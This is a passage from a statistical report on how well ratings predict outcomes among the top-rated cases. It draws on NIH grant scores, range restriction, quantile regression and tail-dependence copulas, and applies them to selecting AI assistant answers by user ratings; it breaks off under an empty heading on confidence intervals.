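The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. The slope of 9.6 citations per point is 28 times its standard error, so Fang and colleagues' data clearly show that better scores go with more citations even within the top 20. The slope is not small either, since ten points correspond to 96 citations and half of the grants received fewer than 128. The correlation is low because the scores cover a narrow range and citation counts vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 600.

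Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but they found no significant differences between neighbouring scores from 3 to 20. This null result is weak evidence that the curve is flat over that range. With roughly 5,000 grants at each score, the difference in citations between neighbouring scores has a standard error of about 12. Even if citations fell steadily by 9.6 per point, only about one comparison in eight would be significant.

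Fang and colleagues raise a better objection to the slope itself. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition for grants grew and the scores of successful applications improved. These trends could link good scores to high citation counts even if reviewers had no insight. However, the association remained in Li and Agha's comparisons within the same committee and year, which remove most of this effect.

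### How much range restriction explains

Lindner and Nakamura, two NIH employees, had objected to this kind of analysis in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015), before Fang and colleagues published theirs. They studied 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded applications had scores of 30 or better. Only funded projects have outcomes to count, so any correlation between scores and outcomes is calculated from a narrow band of scores.

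Lindner and Nakamura cite a screening test for pilots by the psychologist Robert Thorndike. Scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The formula for normal data predicts a fall to 0.34, so range restriction accounts for much of the drop. The rest may be due to chance, to recording the outcome only as pass or fail, or to the test predicting success less well among the best applicants, but comparing the two correlations is not enough to separate these explanations.

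The formula can also help interpret the correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found. Percentile scores have a standard deviation of about 29 across all applications, compared with 5.6 among the grants they studied. If the relation were a straight line with constant scatter, a correlation of about 0.4 across all applications would shrink to 0.09 among those grants. But the relation cannot be a straight line over the whole range. The grants in Li and Agha's sample averaged 291 citations at an average score of 14, so with a loss of 9.6 citations per point, the expected number would reach zero at a score of about 45 and be negative after that. The correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a respectable correlation across all applications, but 0.4 should not be taken as an estimate of that correlation.

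Lindner and Nakamura's second objection is that the NIH also select on the expected outcome. About 15% of the funded applications were "out of order", meaning that the NIH funded them ahead of applications with better scores. Between scores of 35 and 40, officials funded only about one application in 32, presumably the most promising, and often negotiated changes first. Li and Agha's curve shows signs of this selection, because worse scores went with more citations beyond a score of 50, where about 1% of their grants lie. The bias resembles that of the invented sample above but should be weaker, because officials can select only on the outcome they expect, not on the outcome itself.

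Researchers can overcome a narrow range of ratings by observing outcomes outside it. In 2009 the NIH received extra money from an economic stimulus law and used part of it to fund applications that had just missed the cut-off. Park, Lee and Kim (2014) found in *Project Selection in NIH* that these projects' publications had 13.8% less impact per dollar than those of regularly funded projects, mainly because of the R01 grants. In *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015) compared 165 such grants for heart, lung and blood research with 458 regular ones and found no significant difference. The median impact per million dollars was 2.15 for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the regular ones. The spread within each group suggests a standard error of roughly 0.3 for that difference. A 13.8% deficit would be about 0.28, or about one standard error, so the smaller study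 could easily have missed it.

Whether scores predict success also depends partly on whether success means more highly cited articles or more of them for the money. Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, followed 6,873 heart-research grants, which led to 62,468 articles, 13,507 of them cited more often than 90% of comparable articles. Grants with better scores had modestly more of these highly cited articles, but the area under the curve was 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. This is the same type of measure as Fang and colleagues' 54%, and a narrow range of scores lowers it too. In dataset A it would fall from 0.73 overall to about 0.60 in the top decile. Applications with better scores also received larger budgets, and Lauer and colleagues found no association between scores and the number of highly cited articles per million dollars.

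### Reading a weak correlation at the top

The weak correlations in these studies are not evidence of tail divergence. To show that the scores work worse at the top than elsewhere, a researcher would have to compare the correlation among the best applications with the value expected from range restriction. That requires outcomes across the whole range of scores, which the NIH data lack because rejected projects have no results to count. The evidence that does bear on the question, Li and Agha's curve, suggests the opposite. A developer of AI assistants can make this comparison more easily, because people also use low-rated answers and can report what happened.

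The weak correlation still matters despite range restriction. Anyone predicting whether one grant will do better than another within the top 20 faces a correlation of 0.09, and correcting it upwards would estimate the correlation for a different group. Fang and colleagues are right that the scores predict little about how individual grants in that range will do.

Whether a lottery would be harmless depends on average outcomes, so the slope is the relevant number. If the NIH could fund half of the applications in the top 20, choosing the best-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about 5 points. At 9.6 citations per point, that is 48 more citations per grant, about a sixth of the average. Similarly, a developer who selects among millions of answers can raise the average outcome with ratings that barely predict the outcome of any single conversation, provided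 the slope at the top is positive.

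## Quantile regression of outcomes on ratings

A positive slope among the highest ratings describes only the average outcome, so it can hide harm to a minority. Quantile regression can reveal that harm because it fits a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of the average. For example, a line fitted to the 5th percentile estimates the value below which the worst 5% of outcomes fall at each rating.

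### How the loss function selects a percentile

Ordinary regression chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the outcomes. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, replaced the square with a loss that weights outcomes above and below the line differently. Let q be the chosen quantile (0.05 for the 5th percentile) and u the outcome minus the value of the line. Then

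loss(u) = q × u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − q) × |u| if u < 0

With q = 0.05, an outcome one point above the line costs 0.05, and an outcome one point below it costs 0.95.

An example with 100 conversations that share the same rating shows why this leads to the 5th percentile. Suppose 10 outcomes lie below the line and 90 above. Per unit of distance, raising the line slightly adds 0.95 to the total loss for each outcome below and subtracts 0.05 for each outcome above. The total changes by 10 × 0.95 − 90 × 0.05 = +5, so the line should go down. With only 2 outcomes below, the change is 2 × 0.95 − 98 × 0.05 = −3, so the line should go up. The increases and decreases cancel when exactly 5 outcomes lie below.

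At q = 0.5, points above and below the line have equal weight, and the method finds the line with the smallest sum of absolute distances, which passes through the median. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces this special case to the 18th century but knows of nobody who considered other percentiles before he and Bassett did in the 1970s.

With this loss, the fit depends on which side of the line each outcome is on, so an outcome already below the line can become far worse without moving the line. The 5th percentile therefore shows where the worst 5% of outcomes begin, but not how bad they get. To measure that, an analyst also has to average the outcomes below the line.

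### The percentile belongs to the outcome

A quantile regression at the 95th percentile estimates the upper end of the outcomes at every rating, low or high. It does not single out the top 5% of ratings. If the regression is linear, the fitted line has only one slope, so it cannot show outcomes that rise with ratings over most of the scale and fall at the top, whichever percentile the analyst chooses.

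Dataset B shows the consequence. Suppose its scatter is normal. Because the scatter is the same at every rating, each percentile of the outcome follows the same bent path as the average, with a slope of 0.6 up to the 90th percentile of ratings and −0.4 above it. With unlimited data, straight-line fits give these slopes:

| What the line fits | Slope of the straight line | True slope in the top decile of ratings |
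|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 5th percentile of outcomes | 0.46 | −0.40 |
| Median outcome | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| 95th percentile of outcomes | 0.54 | −0.40 |

All four lines rise, so none of them shows the reversal. The line for the 95th percentile also rises faster than the line for the 5th, which makes the outcomes seem to spread out as ratings increase, although the scatter in B is constant. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, that difference of 0.08 in slope would be more than three standard errors.

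The difference arises because a straight line can only approximate a bent relation. *Quantile Regression under Misspecification* analyzes this situation in general. In B, the slope of each quantile fit equals 0.6 minus the top decile's share of the outcomes lying very close to the fitted line. That share is 14% at the 5th percentile, 9% at the median and 6% at the 95th percentile. The shares differ because each line runs too high for most of the top decile, which puts the 5th percentile line in a denser part of the outcomes there and the 95th percentile line in a sparser part.

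To examine the highest ratings, the analyst has to let the slope change there. The bent line from the previous section works for percentiles too:

q-th quantile of the outcome = a + bR + c × max(R − t, 0)

Here t is again the 90th percentile of ratings, and a, b and c can differ between quantiles. In dataset B this model gives slopes of 0.6 and −0.4 at every quantile, so the false widening disappears.

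*Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2009) uses the same device on 1,000 daily returns of an oil company's stock. It puts a bend at zero in each predictor, so that rises and falls can have different slopes. A fall in the stock market on the previous day was associated with significantly lower returns at the far low percentiles, but not in the centre. A study of the worst results of the best-rated answers needs both a bend in the rating, so that high ratings can have their own slope, and a low percentile of the outcome.

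An analyst who doesn't know where the bend lies can use a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. Koenker describes penalties that keep such curves from following the noise, but sees no consensus on how strong the penalty should be. It is simpler to fit a straight line within the top decile of ratings. Selecting by rating doesn't change the outcome percentiles or averages at each selected rating. On a five-point scale, the analyst can also compute the percentile separately at each rating.

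### When the average rises and the worst outcomes get worse

Suppose that people rate conversations from 1 to 5 and that a well-being score, measured a month later, is normally distributed at each rating. For each extra rating point, both its average and its standard deviation rise by 2:

| Rating | Average outcome | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | Average of the worst 5% | Share below 40 |
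|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 6 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 54 | 8 | 40.8 | 37.5 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 56 | 10 | 39.6 | 35.4 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 58 | 12 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 60 | 14 | 37.0 | 31.1 | 7.7% |

Ordinary regression would give a slope of 2 points of well-being per rating point, while quantile regression at the 5th percentile would give a slope of −1.3. The slope at quantile q is 2 + 2z, where z is the q-th quantile of the standard normal distribution. At the 16th percentile z is about −1, so the slope is about zero there, negative at lower percentiles and positive at higher ones.

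Whether the best-rated conversations look safer depends on what counts as harm. If all users started at 50, 37% of those who gave a rating of 1 ended up worse off, compared with 24% of those who gave a 5. But the share who lost more than 10 points is more than three times as large among those who gave a 5. Advice to take a risk, such as leaving a job, could produce this pattern if users like its boldness and it usually works out.

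The average outcome keeps rising up to the highest ratings, so this is not tail divergence. A developer who cares only about the average should select for high ratings in this case, but one who gives extra weight to severe harm may decide otherwise.

The lines compare groups of users, so they do not show what would have happened to a particular user with a different answer. Koenker points out that reading them that way requires assuming rank invariance, which means that a person whose outcome ranks near the bottom under one condition would also rank near the bottom under the other. In the example, the people who did badly after a top-rated conversation might have done equally badly after a low-rated one, if riskier questions tend to get both higher ratings and more varied outcomes. Errors in measuring the outcome can also lower the 5th percentile by widening the spread.

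### How much data a percentile needs

The precision of a percentile depends on how many outcomes lie near it. In a sample of n cases, the share of outcomes below a fixed value has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). If f is the density of outcomes at the q-th quantile, moving the value by a small distance d changes the share by f × d. An error in the share therefore becomes an error in the percentile after division by f, and in large samples

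variance of the estimated percentile ≈ q(1 − q) / (n f²)

If the scatter is the same at every rating, the variance of a quantile slope is this expression divided by the variance of the ratings. The formula for the average slope from ordinary regression has the variance of the scatter in place of q(1 − q)/f². With normal scatter, the ratio of the two variances is q(1 − q)/φ(z)², where φ is the standard normal density. The ratio is 1.6 at the median, 4.5 at the 5th percentile and 14 at the 1st. Estimating the quantile slope as precisely as the average slope takes that many times as much data.

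For dataset B, the previous section gave sample sizes for detecting the bend and for showing that the average outcome falls above it, both with 80% power. Multiplying them by the ratios gives the following totals:

| What the bent line fits | Data relative to the average | Conversations to detect the bend | Conversations to show a fall above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 210 | 1,100 |
| Median | 1.6 | 330 | 1,700 |
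| 10th percentile | 2.9 | 610 | 3,200 |
| 5th percentile | 4.5 | 940 | 4,900 |
| 1st percentile | 14 | 2,900 | 15,000 |

Fitting a separate straight line within the top decile takes more data, because it doesn't use the other conversations to estimate the line's height at the bend. At the 5th percentile, showing a fall this way takes about 960 top-decile conversations, or 9,600 in all.

The data needed to estimate a quantile slope, relative to an average slope, depends on the shape of the scatter. If the scatter follows the heavy-tailed t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, estimating the slope at the median takes 0.6 times as much data as estimating the average slope, because extreme outcomes affect a median much less than an average. Estimating the slope at the 5th percentile takes 7.7 times as much data as estimating the average slope, because fewer outcomes lie near that percentile.

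In the example with growing spread, about 110 conversations, divided equally among the five ratings, are enough to show that the average rises. Showing that the 5th percentile falls takes about 1,000, so a study sized for the average could show the benefit but would probably miss the harm. Detecting the fall in the 10th percentile takes about 3,500, because it falls by only 0.56 per rating point.

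Analysts must also estimate f from the data. The EViews *User's Guide*, a statistical software manual, distinguishes direct methods that assume identically distributed scatter, direct methods that allow it to vary, and bootstrap methods, which refit the model to many resampled versions of the data. The assumption of identical scatter is wrong when outcomes spread out as ratings rise, so an analyst looking for that pattern should use one of the other two methods.

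### Why standard intervals fail at extreme percentiles

The variance formula gives a valid confidence interval only if the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which requires many outcomes below the fitted line. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 50 outcomes lie below the 5th percentile but only 10 lie below the 1st. The position of the 1st-percentile line then depends on a few extreme outcomes, so its errors tend to be lopsided and the estimate can be biased. *Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) develops the large-sample theory for such cases using extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

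That theory contains a scaling constant that analysts generally cannot estimate reliably. The ordinary bootstrap fails too. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val found a way around both problems by looking at smaller samples in which a less extreme percentile has the same number of outcomes below it. For the 1st percentile of 500 cases, it works like this:

1. Fit the 1st percentile in the full sample. About 5 outcomes lie below it.
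2. Draw many subsamples of 100 cases and fit the 5th percentile in each. Again, about 5 outcomes lie below the line.
3. Compare each of these fits with the 5th percentile in the full sample, which is much better known because about 25 outcomes lie below it.
4. Divide each difference by the gap between two neighbouring percentiles fitted in the same subsample. This removes the unknown scale of the tail.
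5. Use the distribution of these scaled differences to build the interval for the 1st percentile, converting back with the corresponding gap in the full sample.

Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val tested the method on simulated samples of 500 cases with seven regressors. When the errors came from t distributions, standard 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time in most settings. Coverage was lowest for extreme percentiles and heavy tails, but at extreme percentiles it was still below 90% with 30 degrees of freedom, where the t distribution is almost normal. When the errors came from Weibull distributions, which have a lower limit, standard intervals were sometimes too wide. The new intervals' coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, even at the median.

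Their rule of thumb is to multiply the quantile q by the number of cases and divide by the number of regressors, counting the constant. If the result is below about 30, they recommend the extremal method. With continuous regressors, standard intervals did as well as extremal ones once the result reached 15 to 20. The cutoff is approximate, and elsewhere in the paper they put it at 20 or 40. For the 5th percentile in the growing-spread example, 1,000 conversations and two regressors give 25, which is in the range where the choice of method is unclear.

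The rule is stricter for a regressor that concerns only a small part of the sample. For a variable that singles out 2% of cases, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val divide by 50 instead of by the number of regressors. A bend at the 90th percentile of ratings concerns a tenth of the conversations, so the divisor should be about 10 by the same reasoning. Standard intervals for the slope above the bend would then need 3,000 to 4,000 conversations at the 5th percentile and 15,000 to 20,000 at the 1st. The smaller totals in the table above are therefore optimistic. With 940 conversations, only about five in the top decile of ratings have outcomes below the 5th-percentile line.

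The same paper illustrates the problem with birthweights of infants born to Black mothers in the United States in June 1997. For most variables, standard intervals at very low percentiles were at most 15% narrower than the extremal ones. But for lack of prenatal care, which applied to only 635 mothers, they were half as wide as they should have been. Smoking was associated with much lower weights in the middle of the distribution but had no detectable negative association at the extreme low end, so the relation at typical percentiles would have been a poor guide to the relation at extreme ones. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val suggest that perhaps only mothers confident of a good outcome smoked, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of smoking.

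They advise computing both intervals in most cases and treating a large discrepancy as a warning that the percentile is extreme for the available data. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) reviews these methods and their later applications. *Fixed-k Inference for Conditional Extremal Quantiles* (2019) proposes an alternative and also applies it to very low birthweights. The main effects had the same signs as in earlier studies based on parametric models, but some differed in size.

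### Admission scores and first-term grades

University admissions resemble selecting answers by rating, since a university scores applicants before it can know how they will do. *New Selection Indices for University Admissions* (Tam, Bassett and Sukhatme, 2002) applies quantile regression to data on about 1,600 students who entered the University of Illinois at Chicago in 1994. It predicts their first-term grade point average from their high school percentile rank and their score on the ACT, a standardized admission test.

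Both predictors had positive slopes that were larger at the low percentiles of grades than at the high ones. Students with better scores therefore had somewhat less varied grades, the reverse of the growing-spread example. The evidence for this is limited, because the differences were small and, for most percentiles, the average slope lay within the 95% interval of the percentile's own slope. Grades also have an upper limit, which leaves strong students less room to differ at the top and could produce the same pattern. When Tam and colleagues added the average ACT score at the student's high school, the slopes for that variable and for class rank differed more clearly between percentiles.

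They then tested whether the method would change who gets in by comparing two admission rules in a simulated pool of applicants, one based on expected grades and the other on the chance of a grade average above 3.5. Selection by expected grades admitted some applicants with a 29% chance of exceeding 3.5 and rejected others with a 35% chance, but the two rules gave different decisions for only 2% of applicants. (This figure is uncertain because the results table shows about 74% of applicants admitted, while the text gives 48%.) When slopes hardly vary between percentiles, selecting by a percentile gives nearly the same choices as selecting by the average.

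Tam and colleagues fitted straight lines over the whole range of scores, so their study does not show whether the scores still predicted grades among the highest-scoring students. They also point out that percentiles do not combine as averages do. Admitting everyone above a cut-off in expected grades maximizes the average grade of the class, but the fitted lines do not directly give the 5th percentile of the whole admitted class. Developers face the same problem, so a developer who wants to know how the worst-off users fare after selection should compute the percentile directly from the outcomes of the selected conversations.

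### Ratings of AI assistants

No published study appears to apply quantile regression to ratings of AI assistants and later outcomes. Recent studies with suitable kinds of data use methods that describe averages or overall association. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) uses Spearman (rank) correlations to analyze about 5,000 rated conversations. Users who completed their task gave the highest ratings, 4.17 on average. Quantile regression would add little if completion is the outcome, because a yes-or-no measure has no informative 5th percentile. It would need a graded outcome, such as the quality of the finished work or the time saved.

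*MemUse* (2026) studies whether an assistant's memory of earlier conversations affects satisfaction. Across 1,270 sessions, the average rating was practically the same whether the assistant used one of several memory systems or only a summary. A memory system could still please some users and annoy others without changing the average, and comparing low and high percentiles could test for that.

*From Dialogue to Task* (2026) comes closer to the question because it relates people's engagement with an AI system to the later quality of their work, which peers rated from 1 to 5. It uses a cumulative-logit model, a standard method for ordered categories. In this model, a given difference in engagement multiplies the odds of exceeding a rating by the same factor at every level. The model therefore assumes that the worst results follow the same trend as the rest, an assumption that quantile regression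 would test.

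## Copulas and tail-dependence coefficients

Unlike quantile regression, a tail-dependence coefficient considers extremes of both the rating and the outcome at the same time. Risk managers use it to judge whether two investments tend to crash together, because a joint crash is the harm they worry about. A developer who selects on ratings cares about the average outcome, which can fall even while extreme ratings and extreme outcomes still coincide.

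### From ratings to ranks

To build a copula from data, an analyst ranks the n conversations from lowest to highest rating and divides each rank by n, so the highest rating becomes 1 and the median about 0.5. Doing the same for outcomes makes each conversation a point in a square with sides of length 1. The *empirical copula* Ĉ(u, v) is the share of points with a scaled rating rank of at most u and a scaled outcome rank of at most v.

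In a survey of estimators, Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, start from a theorem of Abe Sklar's. It states that any joint distribution F of two variables can be written as

F(x, y) = C(G(x), H(y))

where G and H are the separate distributions of the two variables and C is the copula. If both variables are continuous, only one copula satisfies the equation.

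Using ranks avoids the error of fitting the wrong distribution to each variable. Frahm and colleagues drew 3,000 pairs from a copula with strong dependence between the highest values, and gave each variable a heavy-tailed distribution. When they converted the values with fitted normal distributions instead of ranks, that dependence almost disappeared from the plot.

Ranks discard how good or bad each outcome was, so nothing computed from the copula alone can give the average outcome of the selected conversations.

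### The coefficient and its finite-threshold version

Let λ(p) be the chance that a conversation's outcome is in the top share p of outcomes, given that its rating is in the top share p of ratings. With u = 1 − p,

λ(p) = (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u)

The numerator is the share of conversations in the top right corner of the square, where both ranks exceed u. λ(p) equals p if ratings and outcomes are unrelated, and 1 if their ranks always agree. The *upper tail-dependence coefficient* λ is the limit of λ(p) as p goes to zero.

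In dataset A, λ(10%) is 0.32 and λ(1%) is 0.13. It drops to 0.05 at the top 0.1% and 0.02 at the top 0.01%, and its limit is zero, as it is for any jointly normal data whose correlation is below 1. Ferreira, in *Nonparametric estimation of the tail-dependence coefficient*, credits this result to Masaaki Sibuya, who introduced the coefficient in 1960.

Ratings can still be useful when the coefficient is zero. In A, the average outcome at rating R is 0.5R, so it rises without limit. But both variables have the same distribution, so an outcome as extreme as a rating of R must be about R. The average outcome falls short of that threshold by 0.5R, and this gap grows with R while the scatter stays the same. As ratings rise, a smaller share of conversations therefore reaches the threshold, although the average outcome keeps improving. Among conversations with ratings in the top 0.1%, only one in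 twenty has an outcome in the top 0.1%, but the average outcome is 1.68 standard deviations above the mean.

Assuming normal scatter as before, the coefficient is also zero in dataset B, where the average outcome falls. The limit therefore cannot distinguish a steady rise from a reversal. Finite-threshold values distinguish them better. In B, λ(10%) is 0.23, and λ(1%) is 0.01, the same value as for unrelated variables.

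### When extremes coincide and the average falls

The opposite mistake is to take a positive coefficient as proof that selection works. Dataset C shows how this can fail. It has the same ratings as B and the same average outcome at every rating, but a different scatter. Up to the 90th percentile of ratings, outcomes scatter normally around the line with a standard deviation of 0.6. Above it, the conversations split into two groups:

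- 30% turn out extremely well, with an outcome of 2R.
- 70% turn out worse the higher they are rated, with an outcome of 1.90 − 1.43R.

The average above the 90th percentile is 0.3 × 2R + 0.7 × (1.90 − 1.43R) = 1.33 − 0.4R, the same as in B. The outcomes again have a variance of 1, so the overall correlation is also 0.5.

In C, λ(p) is 0.30 at every threshold from the top decile upwards, so the tail-dependence coefficient is also 0.30. At each of these thresholds, three in ten of the best-rated conversations are also among those with the best outcomes. Stricter selection still lowers the average outcome exactly as in B, because the outcomes of the other seven in ten get worse.

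A second coefficient, which pairs the highest ratings with the lowest outcomes, can detect those failures. An analyst can compute it by ranking the outcomes in reverse order. The table shows both versions.

| Share p | A, best outcomes | B, best outcomes | C, best outcomes | A, worst outcomes | B, worst outcomes | C, worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
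| 1% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The right-hand column shows a clear warning sign in C but none in B, because outcomes in B decline gradually and rarely reach the worst 10%. The second coefficient therefore detects severe failures among top-rated conversations but can miss a general decline.

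Both coefficients can also be positive when ratings carry no information about the average outcome. Garcin and Nicolas (2023) simulate such a case in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*, using a joint t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and zero correlation. Its upper coefficient is 0.12, and by symmetry so is the coefficient for high ratings and low outcomes. The average outcome is the same at every rating, but very high and very low outcomes are both more common at extreme ratings.

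### How fast the dependence fades

Since λ is zero for both A and B, statisticians also measure how quickly λ(p) approaches zero. Ledford and Tawn's 1996 paper, *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, models the chance that both variables are in their top share p as p^(1/η) for small p, apart from a factor that changes more slowly than any power of p. Independent variables have η = 0.5, because the chance is then p². A positive tail-dependence coefficient requires η = 1, because the chance is then proportional to p.

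Coles, Heffernan and Tawn rescaled this number in *Dependence measures for extreme value analyses* (1999). Their measure, written χ̄ ("chi-bar"), equals 2η − 1. It lies between −1 and 1 and is zero for unrelated variables. At a finite threshold it is

χ̄(p) = 2 log p / log P(both in the top p) − 1

For jointly normal data, the limit of χ̄(p) is the correlation. The correlation in A is 0.5, so η is 0.75 and λ(p) shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of p.

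| Share p | χ̄ in A | χ̄ in B | χ̄ in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 0.50 | −0.37 | 1 |

This measure separates A from B because it rises in A and turns negative in B, where the highest ratings and the best outcomes coincide less often than by chance. But it is highest in C, where strict selection does as much damage as in B.

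It is also hard to estimate far into the tail. A sample of 10,000 conversations has only 10 in the top 0.1% of ratings. In B, probably none of them would also be in the top 0.1% of outcomes, and the formula would then require the logarithm of zero.

### Estimators based on ranks

The simplest estimator of λ(p) is a count. The analyst takes the k highest-rated conversations, counts how many of them are also among the k best outcomes, and divides by k. Frahm and colleagues call this estimator SEC. A second one, LOG, is

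2 − log Ĉ(u, u) / log u, with u = 1 − k/n

LOG and the count have the same limit. For unrelated variables, C(u, u) = u², so LOG gives about zero at every threshold, while the count gives about p. In dataset A, LOG gives 0.26 at the top 10% and 0.12 at the top 1%, slightly less than the count.

A third estimator, CFG, needs no threshold because it uses the whole sample. It assumes an *extreme-value copula*, the kind that describes the largest values from very large blocks of data. In such a copula, C(u, u) = u^(2 − λ) at every u, so the coefficient λ can be estimated from the middle of the data as well as from the tail. If the assumption is wrong, the estimator treats ordinary dependence as tail dependence.

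Ferreira's own estimator makes the same assumption and shows how the mistake arises. For each conversation it takes the larger of the two ranks. If M is the average of these, the estimate is

3 − 1/(1 − M)

The estimate is 1 when the ranks always agree (M = 1/2) and 0 when the variables are independent (M = 2/3). But A does not have an extreme-value copula. Its M is 0.615, so the estimate converges to 0.40 as the sample grows, although the true coefficient is zero.

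For copulas in general, this formula measures the strength of dependence in the centre of the data. Lee, Joe and Krupskii (2017) prove this in *Tail-weighted dependence measures with limit being the tail dependence coefficient* and extend the formula by raising each rank to a power α. A larger α gives more weight to the highest ranks, and as α goes to infinity, the measure converges to λ. They estimate λ by extrapolating from a series of α values. The extrapolation covers the region where data are scarce, so it still requires assumptions about the tail.

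### What the estimators find when the coefficient is zero

Frahm and colleagues tested these estimators on simulated samples of 250, 1,000 and 5,000 pairs, with 1,000 samples of each size. One set of samples came from a generalized hyperbolic distribution with correlation 0.5, the same as in dataset A. It has heavier tails than the normal distribution, but its tail-dependence coefficient is still zero. Another set came from a t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, for which the coefficient is 0.44. The average estimates were these:

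| Estimator | True value | 250 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOG | 0 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| SEC | 0 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| CFG | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LOG | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| SEC | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CFG | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All three estimators work well when the coefficient is 0.44 and badly when it is zero. As the sample grows, the random error shrinks faster than the bias, so the bias becomes larger relative to the random error. For LOG, the bias was 3.8 standard deviations with 250 pairs and 6.8 with 5,000. For CFG, it was 34 standard deviations with 5,000 pairs. An analyst who looked only at the standard error would be almost certain that tail dependence exists when it does not.

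Fitting a t copula instead reduced the average estimate to between 0.16 and 0.17, which is still wrong. A t copula also forces the lowest ratings and outcomes to coincide as often as the highest, so it is a poor choice when only the highest values matter.

Frahm and colleagues conclude that every estimate needs a test for tail dependence, and Garcin and Nicolas also recommend testing first. Such a test can't resolve every case, as another of Frahm and colleagues' examples shows. They mixed two normal distributions:

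- 70% of the pairs had mean 0 and correlation 0.5.
- 30% had mean 1 on both variables and correlation 0.9.

All the variables had a standard deviation of 0.7. If the data were ratings and outcomes, the second group could be conversations on easy topics, where both are high and agree closely. Any finite mixture of normal distributions like this one has a coefficient of zero. Yet a plot of 2,000 pairs from the mixture looked much like a plot of 2,000 pairs from a *Gumbel copula* (an extreme-value copula) with a coefficient of 0.64. The LOG estimates for the two datasets were also nearly the same at every threshold.

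This happens because the second group supplies almost all the highest values, and its correlation of 0.9 makes the dependence weaken very slowly as the threshold rises. Direct calculation for the mixture gives λ(1%) = 0.59, λ(0.1%) = 0.49, and still 0.28 at the top one in a million. The top 1% of 2,000 pairs contains only 20 pairs, far too few to tell 0.59 from 0.64.

The limit matters less to a developer than these examples might suggest. Best-of-n with n = 64 mostly selects responses from the top few percent, so λ(p) at those thresholds describes the relevant cases, even if its value differs at one in a million. An analyst can report λ(p) at several thresholds without claiming to know the limit. The simulation estimates of about 0.3 were wrong as estimates of the limit, but a count at a stated threshold is a legitimate estimate of λ(p) at that threshold.

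### Choosing the threshold

An analyst who wants the limit has to decide how many top cases to use. The estimate is noisy with few cases, but using many brings in conversations that are not extreme, which pushes the estimate up in data like A.

Frahm and colleagues use a rule that searches for a plateau:

1. Compute the estimate for every k from 1 to n.
2. Smooth the series with a moving average that covers about 1% of the data.
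3. Starting from the most extreme threshold, find the first run of about √n consecutive estimates that hardly change.
4. Average the estimates in that run. If no run qualifies, set the coefficient to zero.

The rule makes sense if the coefficient is positive, because λ(p) then flattens as it approaches its limit. In data like A, λ(p) keeps falling, but so slowly that a run of noisy estimates can look like a plateau.

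Garcin and Nicolas calculate the threshold instead of searching for it. They derive the estimator's mean squared error (its variance plus its squared bias) at each threshold and choose the threshold that minimizes it. Both the variance and the bias depend on the unknown copula, which they approximate for the upper tail by fitting a Gumbel copula to the extreme cases only.

In simulations, the method performed about as well as the plateau rule, and both can overestimate a coefficient that is close to zero. In one case where the true coefficient was practically zero, with 2,000 pairs, the plateau rule gave 0.08 on average and the two versions of the new method gave 0.07 and 0.06. On normal data, the bias of every estimator grew with the correlation. One likely reason is that a Gumbel copula has a zero coefficient only if the variables are independent, so it cannot represent data like A, where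 the variables are related but the dependence fades in the tail.

Garcin and Nicolas's results for data simulated from the Gumbel copula are harder to trust. When they fitted a Gumbel copula to these data by maximum likelihood, the estimates were off from the stated true value of 0.59 by 0.11 on average, with both 500 and 2,000 pairs. That part of the simulation probably contains an error, because such a bias should disappear as the sample grows when the fitted model is correct.

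Another approach is to divide the data into blocks and keep only the largest value of each variable in each block. The copula of these maxima is closer to an extreme-value copula, which the threshold-free estimators assume. Ferreira found that using blocks of 15 to 30 cases, in samples of 500 to 1,000, improved the estimates for some distributions without tail dependence. The estimates for the generalized hyperbolic distribution were still poor. The method also discards most of the data, since 1,000 conversations in blocks of 30 leave only 33 maxima per variable.

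### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

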